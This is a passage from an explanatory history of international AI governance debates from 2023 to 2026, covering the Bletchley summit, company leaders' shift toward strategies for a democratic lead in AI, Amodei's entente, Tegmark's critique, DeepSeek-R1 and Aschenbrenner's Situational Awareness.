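Ho and colleagues thought a commission would be worthwhile in most circumstances but might not produce a consensus. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 scientific papers, but no comparable body of research existed on the risks of advanced AI. A broad membership would make the commission more legitimate but could make agreement harder.

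A governance organization would have to give states a reason to join. It could make access to chips or advanced models depend on membership. Members could also refuse to import AI from countries the organization had not certified, much as states can close their airspace to flights from countries that don't meet aviation standards. These incentives would work better on countries that need foreign technology than on the United States and China.

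Limits on what governments may build would be harder still. A state might fear that its rivals would cheat undetected or that inspectors would learn its secrets. Ho and colleagues suggested that automated monitoring could check large training runs without revealing much about them. But they noted that countries often fail to agree on how to verify a treaty, as happened with the ban on biological weapons.

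The collaborative is the most relevant of the four to the race between states. The windfall clause would have shared money, whereas a collaborative would share the technology, so a country would lose less by falling behind. It could also offer its AI to countries that accepted restrictions. But an AI powerful enough to make that offer attractive might also be dangerous to share. Ho and colleagues did not claim to have solved this problem, and suggested that the collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes.

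They expected some safety research to be easier to share. Outsiders can run many tests on a model without a copy of it. Research into a model's inner workings requires more access, but an older, less sensitive model may be enough.

### From one sentence to the Bletchley summit

On May 30, 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Suleyman signed it, as did hundreds of researchers, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known scientists in the field.

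The statement made it much harder to dismiss extinction as a worry of people who knew nothing about AI. But it proposed no remedy, so people could sign it whether they wanted a treaty or an American lead. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed deterrence.

The British government invited political leaders, companies and researchers to a summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The signatories recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misused or lost control of them. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to support an international research network.

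China's signature showed that the United States and China could agree on a description of some of the dangers, but it did not commit either country to slow AI development. The declaration created no agency, inspections or limits on training, and each country remained free to choose its own policies. The governments also endorsed a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.

A smaller group went further on the second day. In *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), ten countries and the EU, but not China, agreed with the leading Western companies to work together on testing new models before and after release. The tests would cover national security, which governments may prefer to discuss only with allies. Ho and colleagues had warned that a club of like-minded countries can make decisions more easily but may find it harder to bring others in later.

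The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, but the plan did not say what would happen if a model failed. According to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023), participants discussed making voluntary promises legally binding, testing models during training, and requiring developers to prove that a model was safe before deploying it. They left all of this to later summits in South Korea and France. They agreed on a scientific report led by Bengio, and Britain announced an AI Safety Institute to run tests.

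### Why company leaders asked

Alarm at GPT-4 explains some of what happened. Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he no longer thought that AI smarter than people was decades away. Commercial interest probably doesn't explain his change of mind, since he was giving up his job. It is less clear that GPT-4 frightened OpenAI's leaders, who had tested it for more than six months before releasing it and had known roughly what it could do since 2022. Altman told the Senate that it was "a tool, not a creature". OpenAI based its case for an agency on how it expected AI to develop, which its founders had worried about since 2015.

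Public attention fits the timing better. Senator Josh Hawley said at the hearing that it could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Suleyman and Schmidt also pointed to the public and political response. Governments were now willing to listen to company leaders who had worried about advanced AI for years, and those leaders had to expect regulation whether or not they asked for it.

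That gave them an interest in shaping it. Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". But the companies did not all want the same rules. IBM, which sold AI to businesses, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. OpenAI favored licenses for the most powerful models, which it could probably afford more easily than a new competitor could. Marcus pointed out that global rules could also save companies from training a different model for each country.

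#### Distant institutions and a law that was nearly ready

Companies had less to lose from an agency that might take decades to build than from a law that was almost finished. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which would bind companies that sold AI in Europe. In late May, within days of proposing an agency like the IAEA for superintelligence, Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the law. He soon said it had no plans to leave.

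OpenAI had also lobbied in private. In 2022 it told European officials that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that *TIME* published in June 2023. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act. The French company Mistral, which had just taken part in the Bletchley testing plan, argued for regulating applications instead of models.

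The calls for international institutions may still have been sincere. OpenAI said it wanted strict rules for future systems and light ones for existing models, and its position on the EU law was consistent with that. Altman had also asked for an American licensing agency, which Congress could have created fairly quickly. But the companies were most enthusiastic about rules that would not affect their current products. Internal records from 2023 would be better evidence of their motives if they showed whether the companies expected an international agency to exist in time to restrict them, and what they were prepared to give up for it.

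### What existed by 2026

Of the proposed institutions, governments came closest to building the scientific panel. Bengio's group published its first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and another in early 2026. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a separate 40-member scientific panel on AI. Like the panel Suleyman and Schmidt proposed, it assesses evidence and has no power to regulate. Britain's institute, renamed the AI Security Institute, was still testing frontier models in 2026.

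Governments did not adopt the harder measures. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, even though critics complained that it contained no enforceable commitments. Hassabis said that rules for AI had to be international but that agreeing on them seemed "very difficult for the world to do" (Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). Altman's language had also changed by then. In May 2025 he told the Senate that he wanted regulation that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). By autumn 2026 the rival powers had no shared laboratory for AI safety, and no international agency had the authority to inspect a frontier training run or limit how fast capability grew.

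## Company leaders turn to democracies against autocracies, 2024 to early 2025

In June 2023, Sam Altman told a conference in Beijing that "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher", Zheng reported. In July 2024, he wrote in the *Washington Post* that the world had to choose between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian governments, and that "there is no third option". In October 2024, Dario Amodei, who had helped propose an international scientific panel in 2023, argued for a coalition of democracies that would get ahead of its rivals. Neither man gave up on international cooperation entirely, but both now wanted to secure a lead first.

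### Altman's two futures

Altman's article appeared on July 25, 2024. He warned that America's lead in AI was "far from guaranteed", because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to catch up. If they got ahead, they could force companies to share user data and could develop new cyberweapons. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*, lists his four requests:

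1. Strong security measures, so that an American-led coalition keeps its lead.
2. Much more infrastructure, from data centers to power plants.
3. A "commercial diplomacy policy" covering export controls and foreign investment.
4. New models for setting global norms on how people develop and use AI.

Altman's last request kept part of his 2023 position. He still thought that an agency like the IAEA was one possibility, and that the United States should keep talking to China. But he also suggested ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, as a model. ICANN is much weaker than the agency OpenAI proposed in 2023, because it has no inspectors and cannot stop anyone from building a dangerous computer program.

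Altman had also relied on American control over chips in 2023, but then it was meant to bring other countries under common rules, whereas in 2024 it was meant to keep some of them behind.

The same day, the director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, agreed in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* that cybersecurity and export controls were necessary but thought them insufficient. That October the group complained in *Sam Altman’s Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) that Altman wanted government money and had made no concrete safety proposals. The complaint about safety is slightly unfair, since security is itself a safety measure when nobody can control how thieves use a stolen model. But Altman did not ask for any new limit on OpenAI. In *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, GZERO Media detected an "undertone" that Washington should trust the industry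 to regulate itself.

### Amodei's entente

Amodei gave a fuller version of the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. The essay is mostly about how AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty. He imagined systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields that could work independently for weeks and run as millions of copies. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

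He expected such systems to improve human health almost as a matter of course, but saw no strong reason to think they would favor democracy. They could make propaganda and surveillance much more effective, which would help autocrats. He therefore wanted democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrived. His "current guess" at the best way to do this was an entente strategy, a name he took from a forthcoming RAND paper. It works like this:

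1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply chain for AI.
2. It scales up quickly, which in practice means training larger models on more chips.
3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
4. It uses the resulting lead to gain "robust military superiority".
5. It offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support.
6. As the coalition grows, its remaining adversaries become isolated, until they do better by giving up the competition and accepting the same offer.

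Amodei compared the offer of benefits to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. He thought the coalition's lead might be temporary at first, but hoped it could become durable. At best, the lead would bring an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

The entente strategy is a form of dominance that promises to share the gains with countries that support it. Bostrom's common good principle would also let one side win if it shared the benefits, but it did not make sharing conditional on political support. That condition creates a problem, because benefits can persuade a country to join only if the coalition can withhold them. Three months later Amodei wrote that he did not want to deny China advances in science and medicine, and that everyone should benefit from AI. China would have less reason to join if it received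 the new medicines anyway, but withholding them would leave sick people untreated because of their government's policy. A coalition might share finished drugs while keeping the most capable models to itself, but Amodei did not explain which benefits he would share and which he would withhold.

### Tegmark's reply: a race that nobody wins

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei within weeks in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that if the West scaled up quickly, China would almost certainly do the same, and both would cut corners on safety. Since researchers were closer to building AGI than to controlling it, he argued, somebody would then build a system that nobody could control. He called this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides would lose as soon as either one built such a system.

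Tegmark's argument depends on how likely people are to keep control of advanced AI. Having led a research group on AI safety since 2017, he thought this very unlikely, and he challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. Readers pointed to several. Tegmark replied that one of them contained no proofs or numerical limits on risk, though engineers must supply such limits for aircraft and nuclear reactors.

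One reader thought the real disagreement was over which danger was greater, and suspected that Amodei considered permanent authoritarianism much more likely than losing control of AI. Another noticed that the two probabilities are connected, because a dictator can use AI to stay in power only if the dictator controls it:

P(lasting dictatorship) = P(lasting dictatorship, if people keep control) × P(people keep control)

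Suppose that, if people keep control of advanced AI, the chance of a lasting dictatorship is 60% when an autocracy builds it first and 10% when a democracy does. A democracy building it first then reduces the overall risk of dictatorship from 54% to 9% if the chance of keeping control is 90%, but only from 12% to 2% if that chance is 20%.

Suppose that racing makes loss of control more likely, and that loss of control would be as bad as a lasting dictatorship. If the chance of keeping control starts at 90%, racing is worthwhile unless it lowers that chance by more than 50 percentage points. If the chance starts at 20%, a drop of about 11 points would cancel the benefit. These numbers are invented, and the example favors racing because it assumes that the democracy is sure to win if it races and that an autocracy will build advanced AI if the democracy holds back. Even so, it shows how two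 people who fear dictatorship equally can reach opposite conclusions about the entente.

Tegmark rejected the assumption that someone had to build AGI soon. He proposed that countries develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, and allow any system that met national safety standards. Companies would have to prove that their systems were safe, much as a reactor's operators must show that the risk of a meltdown is below 0.0001% a year. AGI would have to wait until someone could meet such a standard. He expected the United States and China to adopt these rules out of self-interest, as they had for medicines and aircraft, and then to press other countries to do the same.

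Some readers who accepted Tegmark's criticism of the entente were less convinced by his alternative, "controllable AI". One pointed out that safety researchers were already trying to build controllable AI, and the new name did not explain how to do it. Another warned that someone could use a controllable assistant to build an uncontrollable system. Tegmark answered that reasonable standards would ban fully unrestricted assistants. The hardest question for him was what the United States should do if it had compelling evidence that China would not cooperate. National standards would still make American AI safer, but they would not protect Americans from an uncontrollable system built in China.

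### Rivals who may not wait

The entente also depends on its adversaries peacefully accepting their growing weakness for several years. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei's talk of military superiority gives China and Russia good reason to fear an American project. They think the United States could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence could do, did not know about the project, or believed they could win. Amodei had published his strategy, and a project on this scale would be very hard to hide. Rivals who expected to win might not attack, but the race would then be close, leaving little time for safety.

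They do not assume that a rival would start an all-out nuclear war. A government might decide that a limited cyber or conventional attack on data centers was less dangerous than letting the United States become permanently stronger.

Supporters of the entente can reply that an AI lead might not threaten a nuclear power's survival. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, China would have less reason to attack, but the coalition would also find it harder to force China to give up the competition and would have to rely more on its offer of benefits. China would then have to trust a coalition that had spent years trying to hold it back.

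Another danger is that a decisive lead would concentrate power inside the winning country. Katzke and Futerman think a hurried, secret project would make this worse because the public would have no say. The magazine Current Affairs later called Amodei's view of good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and objected to giving the American military so much power. By January 2026, according to The Decoder, Amodei wanted democracies to use AI only in ways that would not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This limit is sensible, but citizens would find it hardest to enforce against a government that already had overwhelming AI.

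### DeepSeek and a one-sided world

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on some reasoning tasks. Nvidia's share price fell about 17%, and many people concluded that China could compete without large numbers of advanced chips. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that export controls on chips now mattered even more.

DeepSeek had reported spending about $6 million to train V3, the model underneath R1, while Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars on Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a year earlier. Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell fourfold each year, so a model that cost $40 million would cost about $10 million to match a year later. He also thought V3 was about a factor of two behind on the scaling curve, which lowered the expected cost to about $5 million. By this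 reckoning, DeepSeek was good at engineering but its costs followed the usual trend, though this time a Chinese company had reached that point on the trend first.

Companies would also spend their savings on better models. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000, worth roughly $1 billion. Smugglers might hide purchases of that size, he argued, but not purchases of $10 billion or $100 billion. Well-enforced controls would therefore decide which of two worlds people ended up in:

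- In a *bipolar* world, China gets millions of chips, and both countries have powerful AI. China might then direct more of its talent and money to military uses and, with its large industrial base, take the lead in everything.
- In a *unipolar* world, China cannot get enough chips, and only the United States and its allies have powerful AI. They might then use it to build better AI and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

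Amodei admitted that nobody knew whether a unipolar world would last. He had written in October that recursive self-improvement would probably happen but would have a smaller effect than people might imagine, because experiments and factories take time. A smaller effect would make a lasting lead less likely, though still possible. 404 Media objected that American and Chinese AI dystopias were not the only choices, even if AI became as powerful as Amodei expected.

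Nvidia argued that the controls would simply drive Chinese customers to Huawei, which makes its own AI chips. In an interview with ChinaTalk the following month, Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years. He thought this hardly mattered because the critical period would be 2026 and 2027, or 2030 at the latest. The case for controls depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives. If it takes another twenty years, the controls might help Huawei without giving democracies a lead when they need one.

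#### Using a lead to buy time

In the same interview, Amodei gave his best defense of the strategy. He argued that if the United States and China were level, neither could slow down without falling behind. If the United States were two years ahead, it could spend perhaps six months of that lead making its systems safe and still be ahead. Controls would widen the gap without requiring American companies to speed up. He added that a law could bind every Western company equally, but nothing comparable could bind both superpowers.

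Amodei still thought the United States should try to cooperate with China. If treaties made things 10% safer, he said, people should "absolutely seize that 10%". He doubted that the superpowers would agree to a pause without a convincing demonstration that AI endangered civilization. He told campaigners for a pause that producing such evidence should be their first priority.

Amodei repeated the argument in April 2025 in an essay on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. He wrote that a one- or two-year lead might give researchers time to develop a reliable way to check models for hidden problems. But in a footnote he doubted that even companies within democracies could slow down, given the money at stake, and compared the effort to "trying to stop a freight train with your toe".

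This is a serious weakness in his defense. Export controls could give the United States a two-year lead over China, but they would not stop OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from racing one another during those two years. The extra time would make AI safer only if a law or an agreement made the companies use it for that purpose.

### What OpenAI asked the White House for

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among those that responded, according to Just Security. OpenAI's submission of March 13 (OpenAI, 2025) began by quoting the president's order on sustaining America's "global dominance" in AI. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek's R1 was at best on par with several American models, but that it showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

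OpenAI proposed a partnership in which companies would share information about risks and capabilities with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Less than two years earlier, Altman had asked senators to consider compulsory licenses. Companies that took part would get a single point of contact in Washington, intelligence about threats and protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year and argued that they would burden American companies more than Chinese ones, because states could enforce them more easily against American companies.

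Abroad, OpenAI wanted to keep the existing three tiers of countries but change which countries belonged in each. Countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" could join the top tier, with no national cap on computing power. Those with a history of letting restricted chips leak to China would face stricter security rules until they improved. China and a few countries aligned with it would have no access to "democratic AI systems". The plan resembles the entente, with access to American technology as the reward for joining, but the company also described it in terms of market share. OpenAI wanted governments to coordinate global bans on Huawei's AI chips.

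OpenAI, which publishers and authors were suing, also wanted the law to protect its ability to train models on copyrighted material. It argued that Chinese developers probably already had access to the same data and would not respect foreign copyright. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, stressed that OpenAI was using the rivalry with China to seek this protection. The competitive disadvantage may be real, but the same argument would excuse American companies from almost any rule that China does not enforce.

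### Why the message changed

Several explanations for the change are plausible, and the dates help to separate them.

Some of these leaders may have come to expect powerful AI sooner, before a treaty could be negotiated. In May 2023 OpenAI wrote that AI could surpass experts in most fields within ten years. By October 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI might be two years away, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* had made a similar forecast in June. But Amodei's expectations may not have changed much. He had told an interviewer in August 2023 that a model could seem like a generally well-educated person within two or three years. Tegmark cited the same forecasts, including Amodei's, and concluded that racing would be suicidal.

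Chinese progress explains the company leaders' turn better in 2025 than in 2024. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 after Altman's article and Amodei's essay on the entente, so these models cannot have prompted either. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he had regarded DeepSeek as China's most capable AI company for more than a year, and that view might have influenced him before the releases. Altman cited older evidence, China's 2017 announcement that it aimed to lead in AI by 2030. R1 gave OpenAI a new reason to warn that the US lead was narrowing. Demis Hassabis also knew about R1, but in February 2025 he still said that rules for AI had to be international.

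OpenAI's need for electricity and money is easier to connect to what it said. Altman asked for data centers and power plants in July 2024, and by February 2025 OpenAI was considering data center campuses in 16 states, NBC Chicago reported. Officials who feared China had more reason to help OpenAI build them. Such needs explain less about Amodei, whose main request was for chip controls, which would have held back Anthropic's Chinese competitors but not raised it any money. Mark Zuckerberg was also building enormous data centers, but two days before Altman's article he argued that American companies should publish their models openly, because keeping them closed would not keep them from China. He too claimed that his approach was best for the United States and its allies, and all three leaders' ideas of the national interest suited their own companies' plans.

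Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, too late to explain the original change, though his win probably explains some of the language OpenAI used the following March. Fear of regulation fits the timing better. In the summer of 2024, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions. OpenAI opposed it in August, partly on grounds of national security, and the governor vetoed it in September.

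But after the same bill was amended, Anthropic said the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the usual argument against such laws, that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, was "absolutely correct". But he used it to argue for chip controls, which he hoped would make room for safety rules at home. In April 2025, a month after OpenAI asked for relief from state laws, he suggested that California require companies to disclose their safety practices.

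The best-supported explanation for Amodei's position is sincere concern about autocracy. He told ChinaTalk that he had long thought it important to keep the United States ahead of China and was only now discussing it. That recollection is weak evidence on its own, but in July 2023 he had urged the Senate to secure the AI supply chain so that America could maintain its lead. Anthropic later restated the view that democracies must lead in AI. Tegmark also feared AI-backed dictatorship but rejected the entente, so this concern leads people to support dominance only if they also expect to keep control of the AI they build.

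Altman had also voiced concern about China before 2024, so part of his apparent change was in audience and emphasis. But OpenAI supported compulsory licenses for powerful models in 2023 and wanted oversight to be voluntary in 2025. Its need for infrastructure and its dislike of state regulation explain that reversal better than China's authoritarianism does, since China was no less authoritarian in 2023.

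## Strategists' case for winning becomes American policy, 2024 to 2025

In June 2024, a month before Altman asked Washington to defend America's lead, Leopold Aschenbrenner published a 165-page series of essays arguing that superintelligence was a matter of national security and that the United States had to build it first. He had worked at OpenAI on ways to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company fired him that April. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he said he was fired for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document. Over the next year and a half, American officials came to describe AI in similar terms, but they left out several steps his argument needed.

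### The argument of *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. If current trends continue, AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job by about 2027.
2. Millions of these systems will then speed up AI research and soon produce superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage.
4. China could catch up by stealing from poorly guarded American laboratories.
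5. The US government will therefore take charge of the work, as it did with the atomic bomb.
6. A healthy lead will give democracies time to make AI safe and then offer their rivals a deal.

Someone can accept the forecast in the first two steps without accepting the strategy in the last two. Tegmark, for example, expected AGI about as soon as Aschenbrenner did.

#### From trends to superintelligence

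The forecast counts orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. An algorithm that needs a tenth as much computing counts the same as ten times the computing power. In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner estimated that computing power and algorithms were each improving by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year.

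He estimated the gain from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 at 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, and compared the difference in ability to that between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. His best guess was a gain of about five more orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, by the end of 2027, which he expected to bring another jump in ability of the same size.

That guess is higher than the trends alone would give, since tenfold growth a year for four years gives a factor of only 10,000. Aschenbrenner expected a factor of about 100 from algorithms, so computing had to supply another factor of 1,000, which would take a cluster of chips costing over $100 billion. He called a cluster of that size plausible and one costing tens of billions very likely. His full range was from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of a million. The comparison with children is much less precise than the arithmetic,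 because nobody has a scale showing that the step from a high-school student to an AI researcher is equal to the one before it.

Aschenbrenner also expected developers to remove models' obvious handicaps, a process he called "unhobbling". In 2024 a model could usefully think about a problem for only a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), equivalent to a few minutes of human thought. A few million would be equivalent to several months. Research on the board game Hex had found that 1.2 orders of magnitude more thinking could replace about one order of magnitude of training. If language models behaved similarly, four orders of magnitude more thinking would be worth about three of training. This was a good prediction. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and its competitors soon followed.

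Aschenbrenner expected the next stage to be much faster. At half an order of magnitude a year, algorithms take a decade to improve by five orders of magnitude. He thought hundreds of millions of automated AI researchers could make the same progress in a year or less. A common objection is that researchers also need chips for their experiments, and copying the researchers does not produce more chips. He thought automated researchers would get much more out of each experiment. But he admitted that his estimates were very uncertain and that progress might stall if developers ran out of training data.

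#### From superintelligence to a government project

In the chapter *The free world must prevail*, Aschenbrenner made a military argument. He thought superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a two-year lead equals 20 years of ordinary research. He used the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a lead of 20 or 30 years can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000.

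Aschenbrenner believed such a lead would overcome even nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles. This is one of the most speculative steps in his argument. The Gulf War coalition fought with equipment it already had, but a country with a new superintelligence would still have to build the drones. He replied that superhuman hacking might be enough on its own.

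He did not think China was far behind. By his estimate, its best AI chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, and in ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. He thought America's main advantage was its algorithms, which might soon provide the same benefit as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But a spy could explain the essentials in an hour-long call, and he warned that laboratories would leak key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security. A later report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), said China had "almost certainly" already penetrated every American frontier laboratory.

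In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would take over advanced AI development by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought that no private company could defend itself against a determined foreign intelligence service, and that no chief executive should have the equivalent of a nuclear arsenal. He argued that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance of AI laboratories had failed its first test. He presumably meant OpenAI's board, which fired Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

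All this was meant to gain time for safety work, which would be possible with a two-year lead but not a two-month one. Once it was clear that America would win, it would offer to leave China alone and share the peaceful benefits of AI if China accepted rules against the spread of dangerous AI. The plan resembles Amodei's entente strategy, but Aschenbrenner would offer the deal to adversaries only once they knew they had lost.

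#### How the predictions look in late 2026

The technical forecasts have been much more accurate than the political ones. Delisle (2025), in *Situational Awareness: A One-Year Retrospective*, checked the estimates against public data and found that they mostly held up. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, counted eight predictions about technology and infrastructure that had come true by May 2026, including one that electricity would limit American data centers more than chips would. He counted eight others that had failed.

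Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do* (2026), which relied largely on an AI model for its analysis, calls Aschenbrenner's revenue prediction his clearest miss. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) instead names his prediction that open models, which anyone can download, would fade. Prajan's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026) quotes a more favorable summary from the *New Yorker*, which also credits Aschenbrenner with foreseeing that Chinese spies would target AI companies.

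| Prediction in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI solves problems better than people with PhDs by 2025 or 2026 | It does, according to the *New Yorker* |
| AI infrastructure spending rivals the US defense budget by 2027 | It does, according to the *New Yorker* |
| AI brings in $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | $60 billion in March, on the most generous estimate |
| Open models fade | In mid-2026 they were three to six months behind the best closed models |
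| AI can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Undecided, but AI is speeding up AI research |
| Laboratories merge, Congress spends trillions and democracies form a coalition | None of this had happened by May |
| The government runs an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | No such project in mid-2026 |

The prediction about AI researchers looked more likely by the end of the year than when it was left open in the scorecard. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Aschenbrenner now expects it in 2028, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026).

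He also has money at stake. He launched an investment fund with just over $100 million in November 2024, according to *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026). The fund made very large gains, mostly from companies that supply data centers, then lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026. His profits support his forecast of an investment boom, but they aren't evidence that the United States should race China.

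### The idea reaches Washington

On October 24, 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. It said the United States should lead the world in developing safe AI, use AI for national security and help build international rules. It made tracking foreign spying on American AI companies a high priority for the intelligence agencies, which were to warn companies of threats. It told the government's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. A framework published with the memorandum prohibited removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons.

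Aschenbrenner had asked for some of this, particularly on security, but the memorandum was not a response to him. In October 2023, eight months before his essays appeared, Biden had ordered officials to write it. The memorandum also gave cooperation a larger role than Aschenbrenner would have.

On November 19, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came closer to the strategists' case in its annual report. According to MeriTalk, the first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which the Commission defined as AI at least as good as people in every area of thought. The Commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon to give the project's supplies its highest priority rating.

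Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. That is often true, but it is a reason to want a lead in general, and the Commission gave little evidence that China was racing to AGI in particular. The original Manhattan Project is a warning as well as a model. American scientists raced because they feared a German atomic bomb, but the project continued even though Allied investigators had found by late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near building one.

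On January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump announced Stargate with the leaders of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The companies planned to spend up to $500 billion on American data centers over four years. The full amount would average $125 billion a year, or about 0.4% of American output, roughly the share that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each took in their most expensive years. The New Atlantis made a similar comparison and saw Stargate as a step toward the government project Aschenbrenner had described.

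Stargate resembled Aschenbrenner's proposal mainly in its spending. Private investors were to provide the money and OpenAI was to run the operation. Trump promised to help with permits and electricity, but he did not ask OpenAI to merge with its competitors, accept government security or use any of its lead to work on safety. Stargate gave a startup more computing power, although Aschenbrenner had compared leaving superintelligence to a startup with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

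### What DeepSeek-R1 showed

DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration. Its researchers had trained an earlier model, V3, on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. They rewarded correct answers, and the model learned to work through problems at greater length. On a difficult American mathematics exam from 2024, R1 got 79.8% of the answers right and OpenAI's o1 got 79.2%. Anyone could download R1. DeepSeek's own service charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

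Commentators often combined three separate claims, about cost, capability and the gap between the countries. The $6 million DeepSeek reported for V3 covered only the final training run, which took 2.788 million hours of chip time valued at $2 an hour. It left out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of owning the chips, so a newcomer with $6 million could not necessarily have done the same.

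R1 matched a model that OpenAI had first shown four months earlier, and OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, in December. The American lead was therefore a matter of months, which was too short for Aschenbrenner's strategy. It needed a lead closer to two years.

DeepSeek's success was a poor test of export controls. The company trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the American limits of October 2022. The United States did not ban sales of the H800 to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek's success partly reflected a gap in the rules. It was too soon to tell how Chinese companies would do without such chips.

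People on nearly every side found support in DeepSeek's R1 for what they already believed. Amodei concluded that chip controls mattered more than before. His view had some support from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Critics of the controls replied that the shortage of chips had led Chinese engineers to use them more efficiently. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saw a victory for open models over closed ones, since DeepSeek had built on published research. Yoshua Bengio worried that a closer race would mean less attention to safety.

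The *scorecard* also concludes that a race makes less sense if everyone can soon download something nearly as good as the winner's model. Tighter security at the laboratories would then delay China but not stop it. A reader objected that open models were still too far behind the frontier to make the race less urgent. A lag of three to six months matters little if people mostly use AI to write software and run businesses, but it could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion. R1 showed how quickly a rival could copy a recent advance, but not how much an advance would be worth, so it could not settle the disagreement.

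### Paris and the two plans of July 2025

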